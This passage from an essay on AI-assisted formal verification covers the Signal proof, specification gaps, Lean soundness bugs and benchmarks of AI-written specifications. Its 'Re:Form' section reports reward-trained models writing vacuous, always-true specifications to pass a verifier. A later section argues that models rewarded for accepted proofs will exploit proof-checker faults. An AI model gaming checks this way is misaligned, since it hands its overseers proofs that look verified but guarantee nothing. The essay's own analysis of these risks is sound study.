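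The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and only in a model of Linux. Most large applications run several threads at once, and the processor can interleave their steps in any order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. People have verified multi-threaded programs, but the proofs need invariants that hold at every point where one thread might interrupt another.

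### The Signal protocol

Google DeepMind's result, announced on 10 November, is deeper but covers much less code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a system named AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

When two people start a conversation on Signal, their phones agree on a shared secret and then keep changing the keys that encrypt the messages. This limits the damage if somebody steals a key. The thief should not be able to work out the keys to earlier messages, and should lose access to later messages once the phones have exchanged fresh secrets. A thief who keeps access to the phone itself can still read the messages. Libnanews' *Signal*, which explains the result, lists the proved properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise.

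In Tom's Hardware's account, the DeepMind team set the scope and wrote instructions for the different kinds of agent, which ran on the Gemini 4 Carbon model. Agents wrote Lean definitions of how an Arm processor carries out its instructions and how Linux runs a program. People and agents then drafted the specification of Signal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean contain the reasoning about the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program follows it. This is refinement again, from a protocol down to machine instructions. Together the figures match the 6.5 million lines in most of the coverage, although the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's own announcement gives "over three million".

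The project took four weeks, and people worked mostly on the specifications. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with several models to formalize Signal's security goals, and human experts reviewed every result. Agents audited the finished work and flagged 1% of it for people to recheck, while Lean checked the rest.

As a test, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more convincing than a failure to prove the code secure, which could also happen because the prover wasn't good enough.

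The headlines overstated the result. ETV Bharat's full title says AI proved that the encryption of Signal and WhatsApp works, and Tom's Hardware concludes that Signal is safe. The proof covers a small program built around libsignal, the library in which Signal's developers implement the protocol. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) specifies that this program handles conversations between two people, and that the proof doesn't cover the rest of libsignal. The proof also leaves out the apps and the phones, and it assumes that the basic encryption routines do what their contracts state. EverCrypt's developers have verified such routines, so proving this part is at least possible.

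*Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* (UA.News), citing Ars Technica, reports that Google did not disclose what the project cost. The four weeks are calendar time for a team and a large number of agents, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. Signal's earlier verification of parts of the code also made the analysis faster. But even a team of fifty would have put in only about four person-years in four weeks, for a proof more than thirty times as long as seL4's.

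### What is still expensive

Before 2026, people who decided against formal verification did so because writing and repairing the proof took years of specialist labour, and because for most software nobody could write down what to prove.

The argument that proofs take too much labour largely no longer holds for sequential code with a clear specification. Agents have produced proofs of this kind for compiled image decoders, encryption routines and a messaging protocol, and Ochem's and Sergey's experience suggests that repairs are among the tasks agents do best. The cost is still uncertain, because the figure of a few dollars comes from encryption code and the two largest projects were run by companies that own the models they used.

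The difficulty of specification has hardly changed. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the cryptography company's attempt to have Claude formalise results from a research paper. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. People can quickly check that a theorem of a few lines matches what its author meant, but checking a full cryptographic protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

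Several new companies are betting that they can verify ordinary software too. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded one of them, told the New York Times that the methods behind recent results in mathematics will carry over to programs. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, his article on these companies, that somebody must first specify how each application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. Mathematicians have long agreed on what their symbols mean, but browser developers have no comparable definition of a page that looks right. Errors in a specification can be as harmful as errors in code.

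The amount of text that people have to trust can even grow. The Signal proof is 6.5 million lines long, and its trusted base contains, by Libnanews's count, about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, three times the length of seL4's C code. At 100 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once, which is longer than the agents and their supervisors took to complete the whole project.

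## When the proved statement is not the requirement

A missing clause in a specification is much harder to notice than a wrong one, which a close reader will probably catch. The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* calls the resulting mismatch between the specification and the world the "world-spec gap".

### Weak and vacuous specifications

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. A natural specification is that the output is in order:

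for every i, out[i] ≤ out[i+1]

*The Specification Spectrum*, an article on an Imperial College London website, tests a sorting function on randomly generated lists by checking that no neighbouring elements in the output are in the wrong order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes every time, because an empty list has no neighbouring elements. Replacing the tests with a proof wouldn't help, since the empty-list function provably satisfies the condition.

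Requiring the output to be as long as the input isn't enough either. Given [3, 1, 3], the function could return [0, 0, 0]. If the output must also use the same values as the input, it could still return [1, 1, 3]. The missing clause is that every value appears as often in the output as in the input:

for every v, count(v, out) = count(v, in)

With both clauses, the only correct answer is [1, 3, 3]. But a hospital that sorts patients by urgency probably also wants equally urgent patients to stay in the order they arrived, and neither clause requires that.

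A vacuous proof is the extreme case. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose the specification of a drug pump reads "if the patient weighs more than 40 kg and less than 4 kg, the pump delivers a safe dose", because somebody typed 4 instead of 400. No patient meets the condition, so every program satisfies the specification, including one that empties the syringe at once. A proof checker will accept the proof because it is valid.

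Hoare's {P} C {Q} has another loophole, because a program that runs for ever satisfies any postcondition at all.

### Naur's text formatter

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines of code, with an informal argument that it was correct. The program took a text whose words were separated by blanks or line breaks and divided it into lines by three rules. Lines could break only where the original had a blank or a line break, each line had to be filled as far as possible, and no line could exceed a maximum length.

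A reviewer, Burt Leavenworth, noticed in 1970 that the output of Naur's program started with an unwanted blank unless the first word filled a whole line. Ralph London found three more faults in 1971, including that the program never stopped unless it met a word too long to fit on a line. He corrected the program and gave a formal proof of the new version. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart listed seven faults in Naur's program, three of which London had missed despite his proof. One of them was that the program never output the last word unless a blank or a line break followed it.

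With lines of at most eight characters, "to be or not to be" should become "to be or", "not to" and "be". If the text stops right after the final letter, the program drops the last "be". Naur's three rules allow this because they only cover line breaks and line length. Only the word "convert" in the task description implies that every word should be output. The sorting example has the same omission.

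Running the program on a few lines of text would have exposed most of the seven faults. Naur and London wrote their arguments by hand. A modern proof assistant might have caught some of their slips, but it could not have added the missing clause about the last word. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a much longer description of the task to close the gaps. In *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985), Bertrand Meyer found ambiguities and contradictions in that description too.

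### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, with thrust reversers on its engines, and with spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's software therefore kept both systems off until its sensors indicated that the plane had landed. In the terms of Zave and Jackson:

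- R: the pilots can use the spoilers and reversers once the plane is on the runway, and cannot use them in the air.
- S: the spoilers work only if each main landing leg carries at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers work only if both legs carry that load.
- W: a plane that has just touched down puts that load on both legs and its wheels spin up to that speed. Neither happens in the air.

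The crew expected a crosswind, so they landed with one wing low, which is a normal technique. The right-hand wheels touched first, so the left leg carried no load. Water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up. The left leg came down about nine seconds after the right, and the software then released the spoilers and reversers. By then the plane had used more than half of the runway.

The software met S throughout. W was true of planes in the air but false of planes on the runway, so R failed. The "or" in the spoiler test protected against either condition failing alone, but one storm made both fail. The wind led the crew to land on one leg, and the rain stopped the wheels from turning.

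The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions in the changing wind as the main cause, so different logic might not have prevented the accident. A formal derivation of R from W and S would have succeeded, so it wouldn't have prevented the accident either. But somebody would have had to write down the assumption that wheels always spin up after touchdown, and a pilot used to wet runways might have objected. Drawing on decades of safety research, Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue more generally in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification.

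### Errors in spacecraft software

A few well-known cases can't show how common such errors are. In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a classification of 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 134 on Voyager and 253 on Galileo. About half of them, 197, could have had serious consequences, and only three of those 197 were coding mistakes.

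Most of the other errors concerned what the software was supposed to do or how it was supposed to interact with the hardware. Overlooked or misunderstood requirements caused 62% of the safety-related errors involving a missing or wrong function on Voyager, and 79% on Galileo. Proving that the code met its written specification would have caught the three coding mistakes but missed most of the other errors.

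The figures probably understate how often programmers make ordinary mistakes. Engineers test each part of a program before combining the parts, which removes many coding errors before the stage Lutz studied. Still, the errors she counted had survived those earlier tests.

### KRACK

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each device verify which device it shares the key with.

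In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". It works like this:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter to the start.

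The counter matters because the phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter, so reusing a counter with the same key repeats the stream. Suppose the stream is 0110 and the phone uses it to encrypt 1010 and later 0011, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The encrypted packets are 1100 and 0101. An attacker who combines these in the same way gets 1001, the same result as combining the two original messages, because the stream cancels out. If the attacker can guess that the first message was 1010, as is often possible with routine network traffic, combining it with 1001 reveals the second message, 0011.

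The attacker never learns the key, so both proved statements are still true. But Wi-Fi users wanted nobody to be able to read their traffic, which also requires that a phone never use the same key and counter twice. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the proofs didn't cover this because they didn't model the phone installing the key.

Software makers fixed the fault by having devices refuse to reinstall a key that is already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed proof, covering key installation and the counters, that the repaired protocol was secure. So the missing property could be proved, but nobody had stated it in 2005.

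### Why requirements are hard to pin down

In *Specifications Don't Exist*, an engineer at the verification company Galois explains why clients can rarely write down all their requirements before anything is proved. Asked for the specification of a giant system, one client might produce two slides and another a 7,000-page document. Other parts of the specification are in test suites, user manuals, regulations and the team's memories, and these sources don't match. For a very old system, the only real specification may be whatever the system currently does.

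When the engineer reports that a system behaves differently from its documents, clients tend to reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When the engineer asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often say they have never thought about it. In such cases the requirement doesn't exist yet, and the client has to decide what it should be.

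PDF was hard to specify formally, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. A user who can't open a file usually blames the reader, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, working closely with the association that maintains the standard. In a large collection of files, some clearly followed the standard and some were clearly malicious, but for most, nobody could say whether they were good or bad. The finished specification did not match how real readers behave or settle how they should behave.

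Galois thinks most software is like this, and that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are unusual. They have clear boundaries, their purpose can be stated in fairly simple mathematics, and people broadly agree on what they should do. They are also the best-known successes of formal verification. The list may grow, since even these systems took half a century of research to become specifiable. But KRACK shows that the specification of a system in this group can still lack an essential clause.

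### How well AI models write specifications

AI models can now write most of a proof, so researchers have begun to test whether they can write the specification too. The largest difficulty is checking whether the specifications are right. Expert-written specifications to compare them against are expensive, and a second AI model used as a checker may miss the same mistakes as the first.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, avoided both by running the specifications on concrete cases. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and asked models to translate each description into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They extended Verus to execute these specifications. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A good specification had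 to reject any wrong answer a hacked program gave.

One of their illustrations asks for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list, or −1 if k is not there. A specification can get this wrong in four ways, with different effects on a later proof:

| Error | Example | Effect on a later proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | the list may not contain repeated numbers | the proof can succeed but doesn't cover lists with repeats |
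| Precondition too loose | the list may be unsorted | a correct program for sorted lists can't pass |
| Postcondition too strict | −1 is never allowed | a correct program can't pass |
| Postcondition too loose | any position of k will do | a wrong program can pass |

Errors that make a correct program fail verification are a nuisance, but somebody will investigate them. The other two kinds of error are more dangerous because the proof succeeds, so nobody is prompted to investigate.

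Each model had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test, and each problem had more than 200 tests on average.

| Model | Passed every test | Passed all tests with valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
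| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The right-hand column leaves out the tests that a specification should reject. For GPT-5.3-Codex the difference is 19 percentage points, so almost a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should have but also accepted something they should have rejected. Some of these would let a wrong program pass.

A language model can solve a problem and still specify it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a working program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. When shown 191 of its own faulty specifications, the model approved 49.

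These models date from early 2026 and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores probably understate what is possible now. The three lowest scorers also lost many points because their specifications did not compile, which partly reflects their proficiency in Verus. But contest problems are much easier to specify than most software. Each has a short description with exact input limits and an official checker that determines which answers are correct, and Galois' clients had nothing comparable.

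Specifications that people write with AI outside such benchmarks can be much worse. A newsletter from March 2026, *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, examines a project for sharing information about security threats. The project's AI-written specification defined an import as permitted if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. The main property to check was that an import is not permitted if the policy doesn't allow unsigned data and the data is unsigned. This restates the definition, so it can't fail. The file did not compile, so evidently nobody had run the check.

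An expert in such languages, writing in the newsletter, sees this in almost every specification that a beginner has AI write. Experts get better results, but even this expert and a client could not get Claude to write a good property about what a system must eventually do. The expert also expected this criticism to become outdated quickly.

### What happens when a model is rewarded for passing

Training a model to produce specifications that a verifier accepts can make it produce weak ones. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, gave small models a program and trained them to add its specification in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They measured how often the verifier accepted the result, and how often the specification was at least as strong as a reference version. To be that strong, it had to accept every input the reference accepted and guarantee at least as much about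 the output. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Plus a reward for passing the verifier | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Plus a further reward for matching or beating the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding acceptance alone raised the acceptance rate by 30 points and the rate of strong specifications by only three. Some postconditions were always true, such as −1.111 = −1.111, or a condition followed by "or true". Others looked more sensible but were still too weak. For a program that searched an n-by-n grid for a princess, the model's postcondition required only that each coordinate of the answer lie between −1 and n − 1, which a program that always answered −1, −1 would satisfy. With the further reward, the model wrote that the reported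 square must contain the princess, and that an answer of −1, −1 means there is no princess in the grid.

The model wrote empty postconditions because training reinforced whatever the verifier accepted, and an empty statement is the easiest to verify. Nothing in the experiment shows an intention to deceive. Such statements became rare once the reward also depended on strength. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a smaller model trained this way, and classed 60 as weak, 51 as impossible for Dafny to verify, and only 4 as trivial. They conclude that the main remaining problem is writing a strong specification that Dafny can also prove.

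The count of 60 is less reliable than it looks, because an AI model also wrote the references. One "weak" specification is for a program that handles weather data. The reference requires every reading, including humidity and air pressure, to be at least −273.15, a limit that makes sense only for a temperature in degrees Celsius. The model's version requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero, which is arguably better, but sets no lower limit for temperature. The count also includes some cases that failed because the comparison itself produced an error.

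A specification derived from a program may also simply describe what the program does, including its bugs. Yan and colleagues tried six small examples based on common programming faults. In three of them, the verifier rejected the program because it did not meet the model's specification. One was an absolute-value function that could return negative numbers, and the model had specified that the result must be at least zero. The model probably got this from the function's name, "Abs", rather than from the faulty code, and the name of a less familiar function would have helped less.

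### Checking the specification itself

Defenders of formal verification have long replied that a specification is much easier to get right than a program, partly because it is usually shorter. The two clauses that specify sorting stay the same however complicated the sorting program becomes. seL4's abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C.

How much simpler a specification is than its program depends on why the program is complicated. Sorting and encryption programs are complicated because they have to be fast, and a specification can leave that out. A tax program is complicated because the tax rules are, and a full specification has to include them all. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) makes a similar objection to people who expect AI agents to generate programs from written documents, calling it a misconception that such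 documents are simpler than the code. A specification can also be short because something is missing, as Naur's three rules were.

People can also run a specification on examples, as Agarwal and colleagues did. One realistic example is often enough to show that a specification is vacuous. If an engineer enters a 70 kg patient into the drug-pump specification, the precondition is false, which reveals the typing error. More examples reveal more mistakes, although Agarwal and colleagues saw diminishing returns. Examples have the usual limits of testing, but a flaw in a specification often affects many inputs at once, so a few tests of a specification can be more useful than the same number of tests of a program.

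Someone still has to know the right answer for each example and decide when the specification is good enough. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) treats approval of a specification as a decision to record, not as proof that it captures the requirement. In Tan's trial, an AI-written design program for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt, but Tan did not claim that this showed the structure was safe.

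The most demanding check is to confirm that known bugs violate the specification. A developer who checks the empty-list function against the sorting specification finds the missing clause immediately. The Signal researchers ran a similar check by putting two old bugs back into the code. The Codeforces tests included an average of 55 wrong answers per problem, many from real programs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications rejected an average of 89% of them.

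This check works only for bugs somebody has already thought of, and only if the model of the system includes the step where the bug occurs. Since 2017, anyone who writes a formal model of Wi-Fi can check that it detects key reinstallation. In 2005 nobody knew to try this, and the model in the proof had no step in which a phone installs a key, so the researchers could not have put the bug into it.

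## What a proof assumes about machines, tools and surroundings

Even a perfect specification leaves a gap between the proof and the machine. Hoare's proof that his division program works is about whole numbers and idealised instructions, but somebody who wants to divide 17 by 5 has to run the program on an actual computer. Everything between the proof and the answer on the screen belongs to the trusted base:

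- Proof checker: it must reject invalid proofs.
- Compiler: it must turn r := r − y into machine instructions that really subtract y from r.
- Glue code: some unverified code must read the two numbers from the keyboard and pass them on. If it swaps them, the program correctly divides 5 by 17, and the user sees a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 5.
- Operating system: it must stop other programs from overwriting the memory that holds r.
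- Hardware: the processor and memory must behave as the manufacturer's manual describes.

Careful projects publish a list of what their proofs assume. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the C compiler, the processor, about 600 lines of assembly code and the kernel's boot code were correct.

### Fetzer's argument

Hoare had written in 1969 that anyone could, in principle, work out all the consequences of running a program from its text, by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in 1988 in *Program verification*. His argument goes roughly like this:

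1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as numbers and algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical system, where it causes things to happen.
3. People can learn what physical systems do only from experience, which never gives certainty.

A proof about Hoare's program can't establish what a particular chip will do on a particular occasion. Fetzer concluded that using verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability "is not even a theoretical possibility".

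Many of the replies were angry, and some blamed the journal's editor for publishing the article. The logician Barwise reviewed the better ones in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young, who verified systems themselves, answered that a physical logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection hardly matters. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought verifiers had oversold their work, but that Fetzer had confused why a program works with people's reasons for believing that it does. A proof can be good evidence that certain errors are absent without explaining everything the machine does.

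Barwise noticed that these defenders had quietly given up Hoare's claim, and thought they had conceded too much. He saw verification as being like any other applied mathematics, where a theorem is about a model and applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. He called forgetting the difference between the model and the world the "Fallacy of Identification", and found it more on the verifiers' side than on Fetzer's. But he also thought models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

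Some disagreement remains. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts that someone must address every assumption behind a proof, though not necessarily formally, but rejects Fetzer's conclusion. The historian of computing who blogs as egdaylight complains that verification researchers still write "program" when they mean a mathematical model of a program.

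Fetzer was right that no proof can rule out a failing chip. Even a claim to have proved a chip's design correct led to a lawsuit in 1991, over the British microprocessor VIPER. But his argument applies equally to every proof about every machine, so it can't help an engineer choose between proofs. A proof that depends on 300 lines of untested glue code and one that depends only on a processor with millions of users are both inconclusive in his sense, but the second is much safer to rely on. To find out how much each layer matters, somebody has to look at where verified systems go wrong.

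### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay in step when messages go missing or machines crash. They read the code and documentation, fed the servers faulty network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others, finding 16 bugs in total.

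| Layer | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Glue code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | crashes, wrong answers, incomplete recovery after a crash |
| Verification tools | 3 | two could let incorrect programs pass, one prevented verification |
| Specification | 2 | a promised guarantee did not hold |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of Chapar's bugs came from an assumption that the network is reliable. Suppose Ann stores "no question yet" on the servers and then replaces it with a question. Bob reads the question and stores a reply. The network then delivers Ann's first message to a server again, and the server applies it, overwriting the question. Carol then sees Bob's reply but not the question. The proof was supposed to rule this out, but it covered an algorithm for networks that deliver each message once, and the glue code used a type of connection that can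 duplicate or lose messages.

In Verdi, if a client put a line break inside a request, the server treated the text after it as a second request. From then on, the client received the answer to its previous request, so when it asked for one item it got the value of another. Another bug was in IronFleet's verification tools, which could accept an incorrect program if the operating system sent a signal (a kind of interruption) at the wrong moment.

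The zero in the last row is good evidence for the proofs, because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature systems without proofs. The glue code and other connecting parts usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. The team built a testing toolkit aimed at those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the proof checker, so their results can't show that those layers are safe.

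People who use verified software also run the unverified glue code around it. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries that include verified code. CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Symbolic Software is a party to this dispute, but even if CE Labs is right, an application that calls one of these libraries also runs its unverified code.

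### Random tests of a verified compiler

Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can test verified and unverified ones in the same way. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. Csmith's programs have only one correct output, so any difference meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without a warning.

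CompCert also produced wrong code at first, but the errors came from the front end, which reads the C source and which Leroy had not yet fully verified. He later extended the proof to cover more of it.

Another fault was in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for that number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's model of the processor did not include this limit because its developers expected the next tool, the assembler, to reject numbers that were too big. It did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. If the assembler had not checked the number's size, CompCert could have produced wrong code even though its proof was valid.

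Csmith found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, though it found them in the same part of every other compiler it tested. By early 2011 the researchers had tested the newest version of CompCert for about six years of processor time, and could no longer make any part of it produce wrong code.

### Spectre and timing

The processor's manual documents the limit that was missing from CompCert. The Spectre flaws, disclosed in January 2018, came from behaviour that most processor models deliberately left out.

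To save time, a processor guesses the result of a test and carries on while the real result is still being worked out. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work. Suppose a program lets anyone read a list of 16 entries and checks that the position asked for is below 16. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor learns to guess that the check will succeed.
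2. The attacker asks for position 5,000, which is in somebody else's data and holds the secret value 83.
3. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and, following the program's next instruction, fetches entry 83 of a second table.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards both results. But entry 83 is still in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest, which reveals the secret.

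In a model of a processor without caches or speculative execution, a program never reads position 5,000 if the check fails. A proof that the program keeps the secret is still valid in that model after Spectre, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can measure how long memory reads take.

The best-known proof of this kind concerned the seL4 kernel. In 2013 its developers proved that the kernel, suitably configured, prevents one program from learning another's data through anything the kernel stores. They stated that the proof excluded timing, so Spectre, which leaks data through timing, did not refute it. But many people who read that seL4 enforced isolation would have expected it to keep data secret, and the proof did not guarantee that on processors vulnerable to Spectre.

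Part of the team then worked on "time protection", clearing or dividing up the caches and similar parts of the processor when the kernel switches between programs. They found that some processors gave the kernel no way to clear everything. Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google concluded in 2019 that programming languages could not keep secrets from untrusted code running in the same process on such hardware. A better proof about the software wouldn't help, because the software can't control what leaks. The manufacturer has to provide a way to control it and describe it accurately enough for somebody to model.

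### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The layers below a program can undermine what a proof about it is taken to mean, but the software that checks the proof can fail too. In July 2026 the proof assistant Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

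On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that makes the final check on proofs, accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

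Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the kernel was at fault. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length a fuller account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of this statement", and the kernel checks a proof by checking types. Users can define new types in terms of others, for example a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler, auxiliary type and examines that instead. The kernel never checked any part of the original definition that the simpler type didn't use.

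The false proof put a nonsensical expression in the unchecked place. Lean FRO's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes it as an attempt to extract a component from a value of the wrong type. Nanoda did check that place, but its older version had a bug, unrelated to Lean's, and didn't confirm that the value was of the right type. Jeremy Chen reported nanoda's bug, and its developer fixed it, a week before anyone reported Lean's.

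De Moura's team had a fix for the kernel ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report. The kernel now checks the types of these parts even if the simpler type leaves them out. Ordinary users were unlikely to have hit the bug, because the part of Lean that reads their files would have rejected the expression. The false proof bypassed that part by running a program inside Lean that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

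Six days before the Collatz report, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists three more faults that could let false proofs through. One of them also affected comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text.

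### Proofs by systems that search for acceptance

An honest mathematician would hardly ever write the expression in the Collatz disproof by accident. For decades, bugs in proof assistants did little harm because such accidents were rare and nobody gained from exploiting the bugs. An AI model rewarded for every accepted proof does gain from exploiting them. Suppose one attempt in a million happens to exploit a fault in the checker. A mathematician who writes 1,000 proofs in a career has about one chance in a thousand of ever doing so. A training run with 10 million attempts would produce about ten such proofs, and each would make the model more likely to exploit the same fault again. Training of this kind had already taught the small models in *Re:Form* to write empty specifications.

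The risk is greatest when the statement is false. If a program is insecure, there is no valid proof that it is secure, so a model that keeps trying until something passes can succeed only by exploiting a fault in the checker or in the way people stated the claim. False proofs can also be hard to spot. An expert could read through Lean's test case for the Collatz bug, which is about 1,100 lines long in the format that checkers read, but not through the 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof.

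Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AI models are so good at exploiting these bugs. Brossard advises organisations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their old proofs with the repaired kernel. Rechecking takes computer time but little expert labour, whereas a mistake in a specification can require a new proof.

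### Shrinking and cross-checking the trusted base

The proof checker is the easiest layer to cross-check because it does one narrow job, so different people can write their own versions and compare the results. Lean FRO runs a public site for such checkers, and 15 of the 19 programs listed there for the Collatz test now reject the false proof. Two of the other four accept it, but one is an old version of Lean's kernel and the other reads the file without checking it.

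The largest trial of this approach came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people built it independently and got identical proof files. They then ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on the exported proof rather than the source files, which could have contained malicious code. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library, said they were fully confident in the result. iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that some checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the complete exported proof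 by Lean's standard kernel.

Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, which is reasonable but not certain. De Moura pointed out that fooling both checkers in July took two separate bugs, so independent checking still works if people keep the checkers up to date. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Programmers who copy nothing can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately for one specification, and the programs failed on the same tests much more often than chance would explain.

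Another option is to verify the checker. Kumar and colleagues proved that Candle, a checker for a simpler logic than Lean's, is correct down to its machine code. Users still have to trust the tool that checked that proof, but a false proof would then have to get past two very different programs.

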